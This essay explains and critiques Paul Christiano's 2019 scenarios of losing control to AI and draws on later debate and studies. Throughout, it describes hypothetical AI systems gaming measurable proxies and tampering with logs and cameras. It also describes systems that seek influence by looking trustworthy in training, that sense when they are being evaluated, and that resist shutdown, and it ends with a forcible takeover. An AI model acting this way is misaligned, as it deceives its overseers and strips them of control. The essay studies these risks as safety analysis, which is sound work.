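# Paul Christiano's "What failure looks like" and the danger of many AI systems pursuing measurable short-term goals

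## What the 2019 post says

*What failure looks like* is a short essay that Paul Christiano published in March 2019 on the Alignment Forum, a website where AI safety researchers post and discuss their work. It describes two ways people could lose control of their future to AI. In Part I, "going out with a whimper", AI systems achieve whatever people can measure, and people gradually lose the ability to steer their society. In Part II, "going out with a bang", training produces systems that seek influence and later turn against people. Christiano thought failure would probably not look like the stereotype of a single malicious machine that surprises its makers and quickly overpowers everyone else.

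According to Patel's podcast interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), Christiano heads the nonprofit Alignment Research Center and previously led alignment work at OpenAI, then AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute. He joined OpenAI's nonprofit board in September 2026 and explained why in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026).

### Scores, proxies and intent alignment

Both stories start from the way machine learning works. Engineers choose a score, such as the share of photographs a system labels correctly or the number of people who click on an advertisement, rather than writing the rules the system follows. A training program then runs the system, measures its score, slightly adjusts the numbers inside it to raise the score, and repeats this an enormous number of times. The trained system behaves in whatever way scored well. An AI system can usually learn to achieve any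 measure of success that people can define cleanly, as Aguirre points out in *Keep the Future Human* (2023), but nobody can reliably predict how it will do so.

People often cannot measure what they care about, so they use a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for it. For example, they may count the crimes that victims report instead of the crimes that happen.

The other term is intent alignment. In *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* (2018), Christiano called an AI system aligned with its operator when it is trying to do what the operator wants. The definition covers the system's motives, not its knowledge or skill. A system that buys apples because it believes its owner likes them is aligned even if the owner prefers oranges. The standard example of a misaligned system, which Christiano gave on the podcast AXRP (2021), is one that wants the distant future to contain a lot of paperclips.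 He also warned against inferring a system's motives from its training score. Evolution optimized humans for reproductive fitness, but it would be wrong to say that humans are trying to maximize it. Similarly, a system trained to lower reported crime need not have that as its goal.

In the 2019 post, Christiano described the problems he thought most important "if we fail to solve intent alignment". He was not predicting that people would fail, and in the comments he said his median outcome was that they would solve it well enough to avoid catastrophe. He did not claim that his ideas were new. He assumed that AI systems would be in use throughout the economy before things went wrong, but acknowledged that this becomes less likely the faster AI improves. He wrote that with fast enough progress, the same basic problems would play out inside one AI lab.

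That last assumption now looks dated. In November 2026 Christiano told Patel that there was perhaps a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers did not slow down, and that the risk of an AI takeover in that year looked more like 10% than 1%. The slow, economy-wide decline in Part I is therefore one way the problem could unfold, and much of Christiano's worry is now about a faster one.

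### Part I: getting what you measure

Suppose someone wants to convince Bob to vote for Alice. They can try many persuasion strategies and see which ones work, or they can build a model that predicts Bob's behavior and use it to find actions that would lead him to vote for Alice. Either method works for any goal that is easy to measure over a short time.

Trial and error doesn't work for helping Bob figure out whether he *should* vote for Alice, that is, whether her winning would help create the kind of society he wants. Bob's vote is visible on election day, but the effect of Alice's victory on his society may take decades to show, and even then people will disagree about it. Christiano argues that such tasks require the helper to understand what they are doing and why it should turn out well. Data still helps, but the helper needs that understanding to know what to learn from it.

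He gives five more pairs of the same kind:

| Easy to measure | Hard to measure |
|---|---|
| Persuading someone | Helping them work out what is true |
| Making someone feel less uncertain | Adding to what they know about the world |
| The life satisfaction people report | Whether they are living good lives |
| Reported crimes | Crimes |
| Wealth on paper | Effective control over resources |

Easily measured goals are already easier to pursue than hard-to-measure ones. Christiano argues that machine learning widens this gap, because it can try a huge number of strategies and search a huge space of actions for whatever scores best. AI may well help with both kinds of goal, but if it speeds up progress on the easily measured ones much more, those will determine what happens. At present, people who think and talk about the future they want have real power to steer toward it. Christiano expects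 this kind of reasoning to grow steadily weaker compared with reasoning honed by trial and error, a premise that critics soon challenged.

Christiano illustrates where this leads with corporations, police forces and legislators. Corporations deliver value to consumers as measured by profit, but eventually they increase profit mostly by manipulating consumers, capturing regulators, extorting and stealing. Police forces reduce complaints and raise the public's reported sense of security, but in time they do this by hiding their failures, suppressing complaints and coercing citizens. Legislators pass laws that seem to address problems, and eventually the most effective way to create that impression is to damage people's ability to perceive problems.

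In Christiano's story, the human investors who own these profitable companies try to spend the money on what they want. But their advisers have become good at making them believe they have had an impact, which is easier than having one. Investors might look like a safeguard, but they have little effect on the world even though they own the shares, as in the last row of the table.

Christiano thinks people will at first be able to fix the problems they notice by improving the proxy and adding rules against the abuses they find. He expects this to stop working once the system becomes too complex for unaided human reasoning to repair, and repairs themselves require trial and error.

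Christiano's police example can be taken a step further than he takes it. Suppose a city discovers that its policing software has cut complaints by making them hard to file. Officials ban the trick and add an annual household survey. Later the software finds ways to influence households' answers, and the officials, who can no longer keep up, commission a second system to look for such tricks. They have to train it on some measure, perhaps the number of abuses it flags that auditors go on to confirm. That number is also a proxy, and the system can raise it by flagging only the abuses that auditors find easy to confirm. The second system therefore has the same weakness as the first, though Christiano allows that its measure may run over a longer timescale.

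Christiano writes that the "collective optimization of millions of optimizers pursuing simple goals" eventually works against any large attempt at reform. He does not spell out the mechanism, but the natural reading is that a serious reform would lower many systems' scores at once, and each system would resist to protect its own score, without any of them having a plan to disempower anyone. Elsewhere in Part I, though, he mentions the "implicit long-term purposes" that AI systems pursue. It is unclear from this wording whether the systems have such purposes or only behave collectively as if they did, and readers have argued ever since about what goals to attribute to them.

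There may be no moment at which everyone agrees that things have gone wrong. Many ordinary people vaguely sense it, and populist movements demand change without knowing what to change. A state that restrains AI falls behind economically and militarily. Educated people disagree in good faith, since people really are getting richer for a time and the forces taking control away from them resemble familiar ones, such as corporate lobbying or employees who serve themselves at their employer's expense. Some will reasonably ask whether the AI systems' purposes are much worse than those of shareholders or corrupt officials. Meanwhile people have less and less influence over events, until human values are one force among many and not an especially strong one.

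### Part II: systems that seek influence

Part II is about influence-seeking, or acting to gain and keep control over resources, people or institutions, including by force. Christiano's everyday examples are organisms, corrupt bureaucrats and companies obsessed with growth. Influence-seekers tend to spread unless competition or deliberate effort holds them back.

Training could produce AI systems of this kind by accident. A system that seeks influence and understands its situation has a good reason to perform well in training, because systems that perform well get deployed and trusted. Both this system and one that only aims to do its task would score highly, so their scores can't be used to distinguish them.

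Christiano says he does not know how often training would produce systems that seek influence. He worries that it could be common, because a wide variety of goals give a system reason to seek influence, while the goal its developers intended is a narrow target. He is partly reassured that training modifies systems gradually, so it may settle on one that does roughly the right thing before influence-seeking is sophisticated enough to raise its score. But once a system is that sophisticated, if it still understands the intended goal imperfectly, a small increase in influence-seeking would raise its score just as well as a small improvement in that understanding. Overall, he finds it "very plausible" that influence-seeking would arise by default. He thinks it possible, though less likely, that training would produce it almost every time even if developers made a concerted effort to prevent it.

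Screening for good behavior can make matters worse. If people give more responsibility to systems that seem nice, then seeming nice becomes the best way to gain influence, and an influence-seeking system will study whatever test people use. Detection works only while the detector understands more than the system it is checking. Once AI systems outthink humans, the detectors must also be AI systems, and training may make them seek influence too.

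Little of this is visible early on. Influence-seeking systems make themselves useful, earn money for their owners and give sensible advice. Now and then one fails badly. For example, an automated corporation takes the money and runs, or a law enforcement system seizes resources and resists when officials try to switch it off. People fix these cases. If they fix the small failures well, they may never see a medium-sized one alarming enough to prompt a larger response.

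Eventually society depends on automation so heavily that it could not recover from what Christiano calls a correlated automation failure, in which many systems fail together. A system that had behaved well to gain influence may then expect to gain more after a collapse. (Whether many such systems would act together is disputed.) He expects this failure to begin when the world is already under strain from a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack. A few systems fail and worsen the crisis, which exposes other systems to conditions unlike any they trained on, and they fail too. Frightened people add to the damage. Unlike after an ordinary disaster, people are then left sharing the world with capable influence-seeking systems that they probably cannot remove.

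There may be no visible crash. Generals might give an order one day and find that nothing happens. Christiano expects many humans to sympathize with the AI systems, so the sides would not be clear even in an open struggle. He returned to this in lectures in Toronto in November 2026, describing an AI system that recruits human allies and plays off people with conflicting goals, as Gibbs reports in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (2026).

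### Two early misreadings

Soon after the post appeared, Dylan Matthews covered it for the news site Vox and took "influence" to mean social influence. He described AI systems becoming very good at persuading people, much as a startup founder has to win over investors and engineers, and still giving advice that some people followed after a breakdown. Carl Shulman, a researcher who commented on the post, replied that this misidentifies the source of the danger. He argued that the systems that spread are those that tend to increase their own power and numbers, and that conflict with humans can be a way to get both. Christiano agreed that Vox had made a mistake and said his choice of word had probably led to it. He had meant "influence" to include control of the military as a central example.

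Shulman's larger complaint was that the post's phrasing misled readers into picturing a future without robot armies, when in both stories AI systems would end up with military power that humanity could not resist. Christiano readily agreed about Part II but had a slight reservation about Part I. He thought developers could probably build systems that really do avoid killing people, for instance by training them to take actions whose predicted results look acceptable on video to human raters. Those videos would still look fine after humans had lost control, and seeing the problem would require facts too complicated for humans to follow. Shulman replied that Christiano had himself described how a system trained that way might tamper with the cameras. Christiano answered that weaker AI systems could probably catch the early signs of tampering, so this sort of failure would come late.

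But he conceded the main point. Part I was "misleading" because it covers only the last period in which people could still have done something, and that period could look brief to an onlooker. A forcible takeover would follow, perhaps about a year later. He had focused on the earlier period because he thought the outcome is decided then, and because talk of killer robots makes the problem look easier than it is by leading people to imagine that an AI that kills no one has the right goals. Christiano expected force in both Part I and Part II, but in Part I it comes after the outcome is effectively decided.

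### What researchers thought in 2020

The *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, published in 2021, is the best evidence on how specialists rated the two stories, but it is now old. In August 2020 Carlier, Clarke and Schuett sent it to 135 researchers, most of them at organizations working on AI safety and governance, and 75 replied. They asked each person to suppose that AI had led to an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent loss of most of what the future could hold, and to estimate how likely each of several scenarios was to have been the cause. The options were Part I, Part II, the sudden takeover by a single system associated with Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, a war that AI made worse, deliberate misuse, and "other".

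No named scenario stood out as the most likely. The median estimates for the five named scenarios were all between 10% and 12.5%, and the median for "other" was 20%. The average estimates were 18% for Part I and 16% each for Part II and the *Superintelligence* scenario. The median respondent gave those three together 50%. Respondents disagreed a great deal. Every scenario had at least one respondent who put it at 70% or more, and nearly every respondent put at least one scenario at 10% or less. They were also unsure of their estimates, with a median confidence of 2 on a scale from 0 to 6.

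The figure for Part I needs particular care. The survey described it as AI systems pursuing easy-to-measure goals until people permanently lose *some* influence over the future, and excluded any case in which Part II or the *Superintelligence* scenario also occurs. Christiano had said in the comments that a takeover would follow Part I fairly soon, so a respondent who shared his view could not easily tell which category that outcome belonged in. At least one respondent was also unsure which catastrophes counted as due to AI. In the comments on the *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, one of its authors said they had asked respondents to skip any scenario they had thought about for less than an hour, which is a low bar for an expert forecast. The respondents came from a small field and answered more than two years before ChatGPT's release.

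## Why optimizing measurable proxies might cost people control

Part I depends on three claims: that stronger optimization makes proxies diverge from what people want, that the gap grows faster than people can correct it, and that the resulting loss of control becomes permanent. There is fairly good evidence that proxies diverge from their purpose. The other two claims rest mostly on argument and analogy, and they draw the most serious objections.

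### How a proxy comes apart from its purpose

Suppose a city has 1,000 crimes a year, and victims report 80% of them. Its police force has 100 units of effort and tries to get as few reports as possible. Each unit put into prevention stops 4 crimes. Each unit used to discourage reports, perhaps by making the form longer, lowers the share of crimes reported by 0.6 percentage points.

| Where the effort goes | Crimes | Share reported | Reports |
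|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 1,000 | 80% | 800 |
| All on prevention | 600 | 80% | 480 |
| All on discouraging reports | 1,000 | 20% | 200 |

If the force's planning software can choose only prevention, the proxy works well: reports fall to 480 because crimes fall to 600. Better software also finds suppression and puts all effort into it, which cuts reports to 200, the lowest number any mix of the two can reach. The score is much better, but the city has as much crime as if the police had done nothing. Moving the first unit of effort from prevention to suppression removes less than half a report, but moving the last one removes about five, so the incentive to shift effort grows as more of it is shifted.

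The result would change if auditors made suppression half as effective. Spending everything on suppression would then leave 500 reports, and prevention would again do better, leaving 480. Much of the dispute about Part I is over whether people can keep making fixes like this.

Real police forces have done something similar. US police departments track crime with a system called CompStat, whose figures affect officers' pay and promotion. Clarke (2020), in *Clarifying “What failure looks like”*, recounts that in one year New York's reported crime rate was down 80%, while officers estimated in interviews that crime had fallen about 40%. Those figures come from a podcast, so they are rough. Even a 40% drop is large, but Clarke notes that other successful programs began around the same time, and thinks CompStat's pressure on officers may have left cities less safe than they would otherwise have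 been.

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) gives general conditions under which this happens. In its model, people care about $L$ features of the world and want more of each, but the system's score depends on only $J$ of them, with $J < L$. Resources are limited, so more of one feature eventually means less of another, and each feature has a floor below which it can't go. The paper proves that if optimization settles, every feature missing from the score ends up at its floor. If an unscored feature were still above its floor, the system could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to increase a scored feature, which would raise the score, so optimization would not yet have settled.

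"Consequences of Misaligned AI" gives the example of a recommendation system whose designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the variety of content and the well-being of the community, but score it only on the first two. As the system optimizes for those two, overall value rises at first, levels off and then falls. The same thing happens whichever two features the designers choose.

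Features can fall to their minimum values without necessarily causing a disaster, so a second theorem gives a condition for harm. The condition is that, for every level of overall value $u$, the set of states that resources permit and that people value at $u$ or more is compact. Roughly, this means that going far enough in any direction either exhausts the resources or drops overall value below $u$. The condition holds exactly when optimizing any incomplete proxy eventually pushes overall value down to any chosen level, provided the minimum value of an unscored feature is low enough.

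In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth argues that this condition is both too weak and too strong. Suppose people value happiness $x$ and beauty $y$ equally, neither can fall below zero, limited resources require $2^x + 2^y \le 20$, and the system maximizes only happiness. The system ends with about 4.25 units of happiness and no beauty. That is a loss if the world began with 3 units of each, but a small gain if it began with 2 of each. The condition holds in both cases, so it is too weak to guarantee a loss. It is too strong because it excludes every case where there is a limit to how bad things can get, and proxies can fail in those cases too.

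Neth proposes a better condition, which he calls Actual Balance. It holds when some unscored feature is above its floor today and every attainable world with that feature at its floor is worse than today's. Fully optimizing the proxy then leaves people worse off than doing nothing. The condition is easy to believe for features such as honesty or public trust. Neth also shows that the theorem about floors covers proxies people don't value for their own sake, such as a low number of crime reports. In the police example, prevention does go to zero.

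But all of these results concern the long run and don't establish how long it takes to get there. They also assume that the optimizer eventually gets the best score available and that nobody interferes. In an actual society, many systems pursue different proxies, and rivals, journalists and courts could interfere.

### Evidence from sales, votes and persuasion

*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) tested what happens when language models compete for an audience. Two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, wrote sales pitches for Amazon products, campaign statements for political candidates and social media posts about news stories. Another model played 20 audience members with different personalities, who chose the message they preferred from each pair. El and Zou trained the two models on the winning messages, and in one version also trained them to predict what the audience thought.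 A separate model checked the messages for false product claims, disinformation, populist rhetoric and encouragement of harmful behavior.

Harmful content rose in nine of the ten combinations of model and type of harm, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. The most striking result was for Qwen's social media posts, where disinformation rose from 1.66% of posts to 4.79%, a 188.6% increase from a low base. Llama's disinformation on the same task fell from 7.78% to 5.53%, although its posts became more popular. The abstract sets a 6.3% gain in sales beside a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, but these figures come from two different training methods. The method with the 6.3% gain raised deception by only 5.7%.

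El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience described by traits such as age and income. Populism and false product claims rose again, but election disinformation didn't change on average and harmful encouragement fell slightly. They checked one result with real people, who preferred the trained Llama's sales pitches in 56% of 925 comparisons.

So training for approval can make a model less honest even if nobody wants that. The size of the effect across an economy is much harder to estimate, because the simulated customers could not look up a claim, return a faulty product or remember who had lied to them. El and Zou acknowledge that real users might punish fabrication.

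Persuasion was Christiano's leading example, and AI has become very good at it. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four experiments with 6,923 people. In three, an AI or a human tried to persuade participants by text of a position on a British policy, and participants rated their agreement out of 100 before and after. AI moved people 4.6 points further than 56 elite debaters did, four of them world champions, although the debaters had picked the topics and researched them in advance. It beat professional canvassers by 5.9 points. In the fourth experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, AI raised the average gift by 21 pence and canvassers by about 7 pence.

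How AI won matters more for Part I than how much it won by. Its advantage disappeared when Hackenburg and colleagues held it to messages of human length and speed. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted persuasion very well, and better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants could hardly tell when their partner was making things up. A developer who selected a system purely for changing minds would therefore put little pressure on it to be accurate. This is the gap Christiano described between persuading Bob and helping him work out what is true.

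These effects mostly wore off. When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, AI's effect on attitudes had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human effect was no longer detectable. After about four and a half months, neither AI nor humans had a detectable effect on donations.

Persuasion also looks much weaker when people haven't agreed to a debate. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) assigned 3,160 people to three groups. One used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up, another used an ordinary chatbot, and the third used the ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert persuasion shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for the single open conversation.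 On a yes-or-no question, those shifts equal 1 and 21 percentage points. They conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot can't force people to sit through an argument. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, likewise finds no evidence that the persuasive power AI shows in studies carries over to the real world.

This is evidence against the version of Part I in which AI quietly reshapes what a whole public believes, at least for present systems, but it doesn't rule that version out. The covert chatbot argued about one policy, and only when users raised it, whereas Part I describes systems that try many tactics on many people for years and keep whatever works. Most of the post's examples also don't require changing anyone's politics. The police force, for example, can lower its reported crime just by making people give up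 on the form.

### Can people keep up with repairs?

Grue_Slinky's *Critiquing "What failure looks like"* opens with a historical precedent in which people noticed where a powerful new optimizer went wrong and stopped using it there. George Dantzig, who invented a practical method for solving large optimization problems in the late 1940s, once used it to plan his diet. The computer recommended 500 gallons of vinegar. He removed vinegar from the list of foods, and the next plan included 200 bouillon cubes a day. After several more attempts he gave up and ate sensibly, but he and his colleagues used the method with great success on problems that suited it. Grue_Slinky doesn't claim that this precedent is decisive.

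Dantzig's error was easy to catch because anyone can see, without trying it, that drinking 500 gallons of vinegar is absurd. An error is harder to catch when a police department reports 200 crimes instead of 800, because the department appears to have succeeded even if it has only recorded fewer of the crimes that occurred.

The AI researcher Richard Ngo made a broader case against Part I. He argued that new technology usually does far more good than harm, and that people tend to stop uses of it that are plainly bad for humanity. Google's search engine is mostly optimized for measurable things, yet it gives people much better access to information. A slow catastrophe would do unprecedented harm, so Ngo would expect unprecedented support for preventing it. He also doubted that institutions are under enough pressure to hand power to blind optimizers. Voters barely look at the laws politicians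 pass, and politicians ignore much of what economists say would raise GDP. The biggest technology companies have huge cash reserves, and governments can punish them fairly easily. If AI makes everyone richer, institutions should be under even less pressure.

Christiano replied that he wasn't assuming any increase in competition. He argued that organizations already pursue a mix of goals, and that those with easily measured goals tend to do better and control a growing share of resources. If AI makes those goals even easier to pursue, that share grows faster. This is a good answer for companies, which can grow or go bankrupt. But Ngo's point about weak pressure still applies to police forces and legislatures, since a city doesn't replace its police with a rival force that has better statistics.

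Ngo also expected AI to improve people's ability to reason and steer events. He said that someone could have written a similar warning a few centuries ago about machines outcompeting human muscle. Christiano agreed that people might benefit enormously, but said that relative influence is what matters in the long run. Engines are about equally useful for any long-term goal, whereas automated reasoning may be easier to apply to some goals than others, such as those that resemble what developers trained it on. If so, people with other goals would lose relative influence even as they got richer.

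There is some evidence that AI can help repair the damage. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with an AI told to argue for it or against it. The AI could substantially raise belief as well as lower it. But later corrections undid the harm, and telling the model to give only accurate information made it much worse at promoting conspiracies. These results are encouraging, but they depended on the researchers knowing which claims were false, and in the future described in Part I, people increasingly don't know that.

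The same difficulty limits the mathematical argument that people can fix a bad proxy. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that people can reach the best attainable outcome by continually updating the proxy, provided that it always includes the features where a change would affect overall value most and least, and that everything else stays fixed. Neth objects that anyone who could measure all that would hardly need a proxy. He prefers the more modest rule of stopping optimization when things seem to be getting worse. But people would have to notice the decline in time, and some harm appears late.

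The pace of AI change may therefore matter more than the proxies themselves. In his 2021 interview with Filan, Christiano guessed that AI would go from doubling human productivity to making human labor obsolete in one to five years. A city that needs two years to discover that its crime figures are false can manage software that changes once a decade, but not software that changes every few months. Clarke notes that faster change can also prompt earlier action, as it might have if the effects of climate change had appeared sooner. Still, he leans toward thinking that faster is worse, because institutions move slowly even when they are alarmed. Ngo's expectation that people will correct what harms them is reasonable if change is gradual, but much less reassuring at the pace Christiano expects.

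### Could the loss become permanent?

Even a society that fixes problems too slowly might recover later. Clarke, one of the three researchers behind the 2020 survey, thought the original post was unclear about this possibility and described five ways the loss of control could become permanent.

| Mechanism | How it would work with AI | Historical precedents |
|---|---|---|
| Short-term incentives | Whoever gives up AI falls behind those who keep it | Climate change, farming, New Zealand |
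| Regulatory capture | People who profit from AI lobby against limits on it | Climate change |
| Genuine ambiguity | The measured results look good, so critics have little to point to | Climate change, New Zealand |
| Dependency | People lose the skills and institutions they would need to manage without AI | Farming |
| Opposition | AI systems resist changes that would lower their scores | New Zealand |

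The first three rows explain why people would put off acting, and the last two why they might never be able to. The farming precedent rests on a common but disputed claim that early farmers were less healthy than the foragers they displaced. Farming supported more people, which made farming communities stronger, so others had to adopt it or lose out. After some generations, they had too many people to feed by foraging and knew too little about it to go back.

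The British takeover of New Zealand was more deliberate. In 1769 the Māori were the country's only inhabitants. Each tribe had good reason to trade land for British guns, because tribes without guns suffered terribly in wars with their neighbors. In 1848 the British bought more than 30% of the country for roughly NZ$225,000 in today's money. Later they broke agreements, confiscated land and fought wars to get what they wanted. Clarke considers this a fairly close analogy to Part I, and the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah agreed in the comments. But the settlers had long-term aims of their own, so they resemble the influence-seeking systems of Part II at least as much. Farming fits Part I better because nobody had to plan it.

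Clarke calls the precedents far from decisive and suggests looking for cases where the same mechanisms didn't lock anything in. One candidate is the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer, which governments agreed to phase out even though companies profited from them and many products depended on them. Even if the outcome is permanent, it's uncertain how bad it would be. Clarke's possibilities range from gradual human extinction to a world much better than today's, in which people kept correcting the proxies until they measured much of what people care about.

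The economist Robin Hanson raised a different doubt, based on economic research about principals, such as employers and clients, who rely on agents with interests of their own. He argued that this research gives little reason to expect disaster merely because the agents are smarter than the people they serve. Patients, for example, can't check most of what their doctors know, but they don't usually lose control of their lives as a result.

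Christiano thinks the comparison with a bad employee is decent, but he told Filan that with AI there might be ten bad employees for every human, doing nearly all the important thinking and running most of the militaries that matter. He gave several reasons why people would find it hard to take the work back. Nothing else may be nearly as efficient to delegate to, so giving up AI becomes a difficult coordination problem. People may also be unsure whether things are going badly, and by the time they are sure, the systems may have taken over the means by which people would have chosen a replacement. A patient with a bad doctor can find another one or sue, and the research Hanson appealed to mostly concerns relationships in which people still have options like these.

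Some of these reasons require stronger assumptions about the AI systems than others. A society can lose its skills and its alternatives to AI whatever goals its systems have. That makes AI very hard to give up, but a determined society could do so over several decades if the systems didn't resist. Whether they would resist depends on how far ahead they plan. Clarke imagines a police AI that only tries to minimize complaints before the end of the day. It might offer better protection to people who don't complain, but it has no reason to spend years convincing the public that complaining is useless. A more general system could divide reformers, cut off research into alternatives and undermine opposition leaders. The case for permanent loss of control is therefore much stronger if AI systems pursue outcomes far beyond the period over which people scored them.

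## Whether training on short tasks produces long-term goals

Developers mostly score AI systems on tasks that take minutes or hours, because training needs a huge number of scores and waiting ten years for each one would be impractical. It isn't obvious that training on such short tasks could produce a system with goals for what happens in ten years. People who argue about this often use "long-term" to mean three different things.

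### Three kinds of horizon

The feedback horizon is how long after an action developers score its results. The goal horizon is how far in the future a system's target outcomes are. Skill is how far ahead the system can plan well.

Policing software that developers score every evening on the day's complaints has a feedback horizon of one day. It may still have learned how a police scandal unfolds over ten years, because its training data describes dozens of them. Christiano pointed out in 2022 that language models learn a lot about how the world works over long periods, although they train only to predict the next word. The software's goal could be to keep complaints low that day or for the next century, and the evening scores might look the same either way. It could also have the century-long goal but be bad at planning for it.

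### What Ngo and Christiano disagreed about

Many readers took Part I to be about narrow tools with no goals of their own. In 2021 Ngo argued that such tools couldn't do what the story describes. It is hard to train a narrow program on whether a certain kind of extortion will lead to an arrest months later. A program that hides police failures from every survey, while people are trying to uncover them, has to reason about as broadly as a human does. But developers should find it easier to teach such a system a vague goal, Ngo said, since people can follow vague instructions after very few examples. And if the system learns the wrong goal and deceives everyone, Part I describes the familiar problem of misaligned agents.

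Christiano replied that he had never meant to distinguish narrow tools from agents, and that the systems in both parts of his post understand the world in detail. People do the trial and error. They don't know what a system is doing inside, so they try many systems and keep the ones that score well. Ngo then added a note to his essay saying that he no longer fully endorsed that section. Clarke later wrote that he had misread Part I in the same way. On his corrected reading, the systems in Part I are just as general and goal-directed as the influence-seeking ones in Part II, but training has given them a different goal, which is to produce high scores.

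Christiano meant his story to include systems with goals. How far into the future those goals extend depends on generalization, meaning how a trained system behaves in situations unlike those it was trained on. The two men still disagreed about how such systems would generalize.

Ngo thought that cutting reported crime over ten minutes has very little in common with cutting it over a year, so training on the short task wouldn't determine such a long-term goal. He expected developers to train systems on many sorts of instructions, and he thought the systems would learn to "follow instructions" on longer tasks too, a lesson that doesn't favor measurable goals. Christiano thought "do what the raters would score highly" was at least as natural a lesson and would probably get better scores in training. Ngo answered that early in training a system isn't very good at fooling people and may not know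 that raters exist. It sees the instructions but doesn't have to be shown the score, so its motives would probably form around the instructions.

Christiano also described how a system trained to pursue goals over 100 days might come to pursue them over 10,000 days. It could gather money and other flexible influence today, then go back to its usual 99-day plan tomorrow. Or it could learn to build plans for weeks out of plans for days, then use the same method to build plans for years out of plans for months. Developers would also encourage longer-term goals, because software that maximizes wealth over 100 minutes is almost useless. He saw no reason to assume that a system whose goals became longer-term would also switch from goals people can measure to goals they can't.

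Ngo's best reason for optimism was that people don't have to judge a system by its training scores. Type 1 feedback is easy enough to collect that systems can be trained on it. People use type 2 feedback to decide whether to release or withdraw a system, and since they need far less of it, they can put perhaps 1,000 to 10,000 times as many resources into each judgment. For the policing software, type 1 feedback might be the evening's complaints, and type 2 a two-year study by criminologists of whether the city is safer. Ngo expected whole academic disciplines to study the most powerful systems. A system that had never trained on such studies would have had no practice at fooling the people conducting them.

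Christiano expected the gap to be much smaller, because developers will look for training methods that do well on type 2 feedback, which they use to decide what works, and because a capable system may need only a little data to adjust its aims. He thought 10,000 historical examples of one-year plans would be a realistic dataset. But both types of feedback record how things look to people, which isn't the same as what people care about. Suppose type 2 feedback were a human judgment after one year, and the real aim were a human judgment after 100 years. Christiano thought this would be much better than the actual situation, but he still saw a significant chance that systems would do well on the one-year judgment and badly on the 100-year one.

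Later evidence favors Christiano somewhat. In his Toronto lectures in November 2026, as Gibbs reports, he said that AI systems can notice when someone is testing them and already adjust to what they believe the evaluator is looking for. A system that can do this might pass an expensive check it never trained on. But a two-year study of crime across a city is much harder to recognize or influence than a laboratory test, so Ngo's argument still holds in part.

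Neither Ngo nor Christiano thought the matter settled. Ngo objected that much of the argument depended on the idea of a "natural" generalization, which nobody had explained properly, and Christiano agreed that researchers had neglected the subject. Christiano put the chance of getting the intended kind of generalization, if people really tried, between 25% and 75%.

### The case for short-term AI

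Long-term goals matter less if AI systems without them can do nearly everything equally well. In 2022 the computer scientists Barak and Edelman argued in *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over* that this is likely. They accepted that AI would surpass people in fields such as software engineering and that someone might build an AI with long-term goals, but they doubted that *only* AIs with such goals would be powerful in the fields that matter. Since people will have the help of short-term AI, they compared a company with a human chief executive and AI engineers to a competitor run entirely by AI.

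The second company wins easily only if superior intelligence helps greatly with long-range strategy. Barak and Edelman think the world is too unpredictable for that. Advanced weather models predict the next few days better than simple ones do, but the advantage fades as the forecast gets longer. They also cite Swedish army test scores, on which chief executives of large companies averaged about 0.85 standard deviations above the mean and doctors about 1.2. The weather comparison is a better argument than the test scores. Christiano thought the scores showed almost nothing, because executives also rely on experience and on abilities the test doesn't measure, and companies don't choose executives perfectly.

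Barak and Edelman also argue that long tasks are hard to train on. Suppose a system earns a reward only if it finishes a task, and each step has a 1% chance of leading to a dead end. It will finish about 37% of 100-step tasks but only about 0.004% of 1,000-step tasks, which leaves it almost nothing to learn from. They therefore expect developers to train powerful systems on short objectives, which they expect to produce short-term goals. As an example, they describe a language model that could improve its total score by repeating the word "blah" forever. Its first few predictions would be bad, but after ten or so repetitions the next "blah" is very easy to predict, so its later predictions would be almost perfect. GPT-3 doesn't do this because its training scored each prediction separately. In a footnote they allow that short training episodes might produce long-term goals by accident, but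 they think preventing this is easier than aligning a system that is meant to have such goals.

Uesato, who commented on the essay, liked the idea of restricting AI to short horizons but argued that even a company that cares only about profit will build systems with the longest horizon that works at the time. If that horizon keeps getting longer, a policy of building "short-term" systems restricts nothing. He suggested that researchers instead pick a long task and try to do it using only systems trained over a shorter horizon. He also warned that long-horizon systems might need only a small advantage, perhaps equivalent to 50% more computing power, for almost everyone to adopt them.

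Christiano agreed that short-term work would probably be AI's comparative advantage, and that deliberately focusing on it could postpone the danger. But he thought Barak and Edelman had overlooked two ways long-term goals could appear even if nobody wants a long-term planner.

### How late penalties might select for patience

Suppose a company's AI writes the code for its website. Managers could read the code and ask the AI to explain its choices, but they will probably get better results if they also run it and see what users say in the first hour. Scoring the AI on those results also rewards code that fakes user reports or tampers with the logs. If managers find out months later that some reports were fake, the obvious fix is to label those cases as failures and train on them. The AI might then learn not to tamper, or it might learn to avoid only the tampering that managers would later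 discover. In the second case, the AI has to care about what happens months later, so the correction has given it a longer-term goal even though the company only wanted a short task done.

Christiano made a "wild" guess of 40% that tampering would become a significant problem, soon enough to be relevant, if developers kept using roughly the techniques of 2022. The figure is for tampering that seriously reduces how useful AI is, not for the chance that systems acquire long-term goals, let alone take over.

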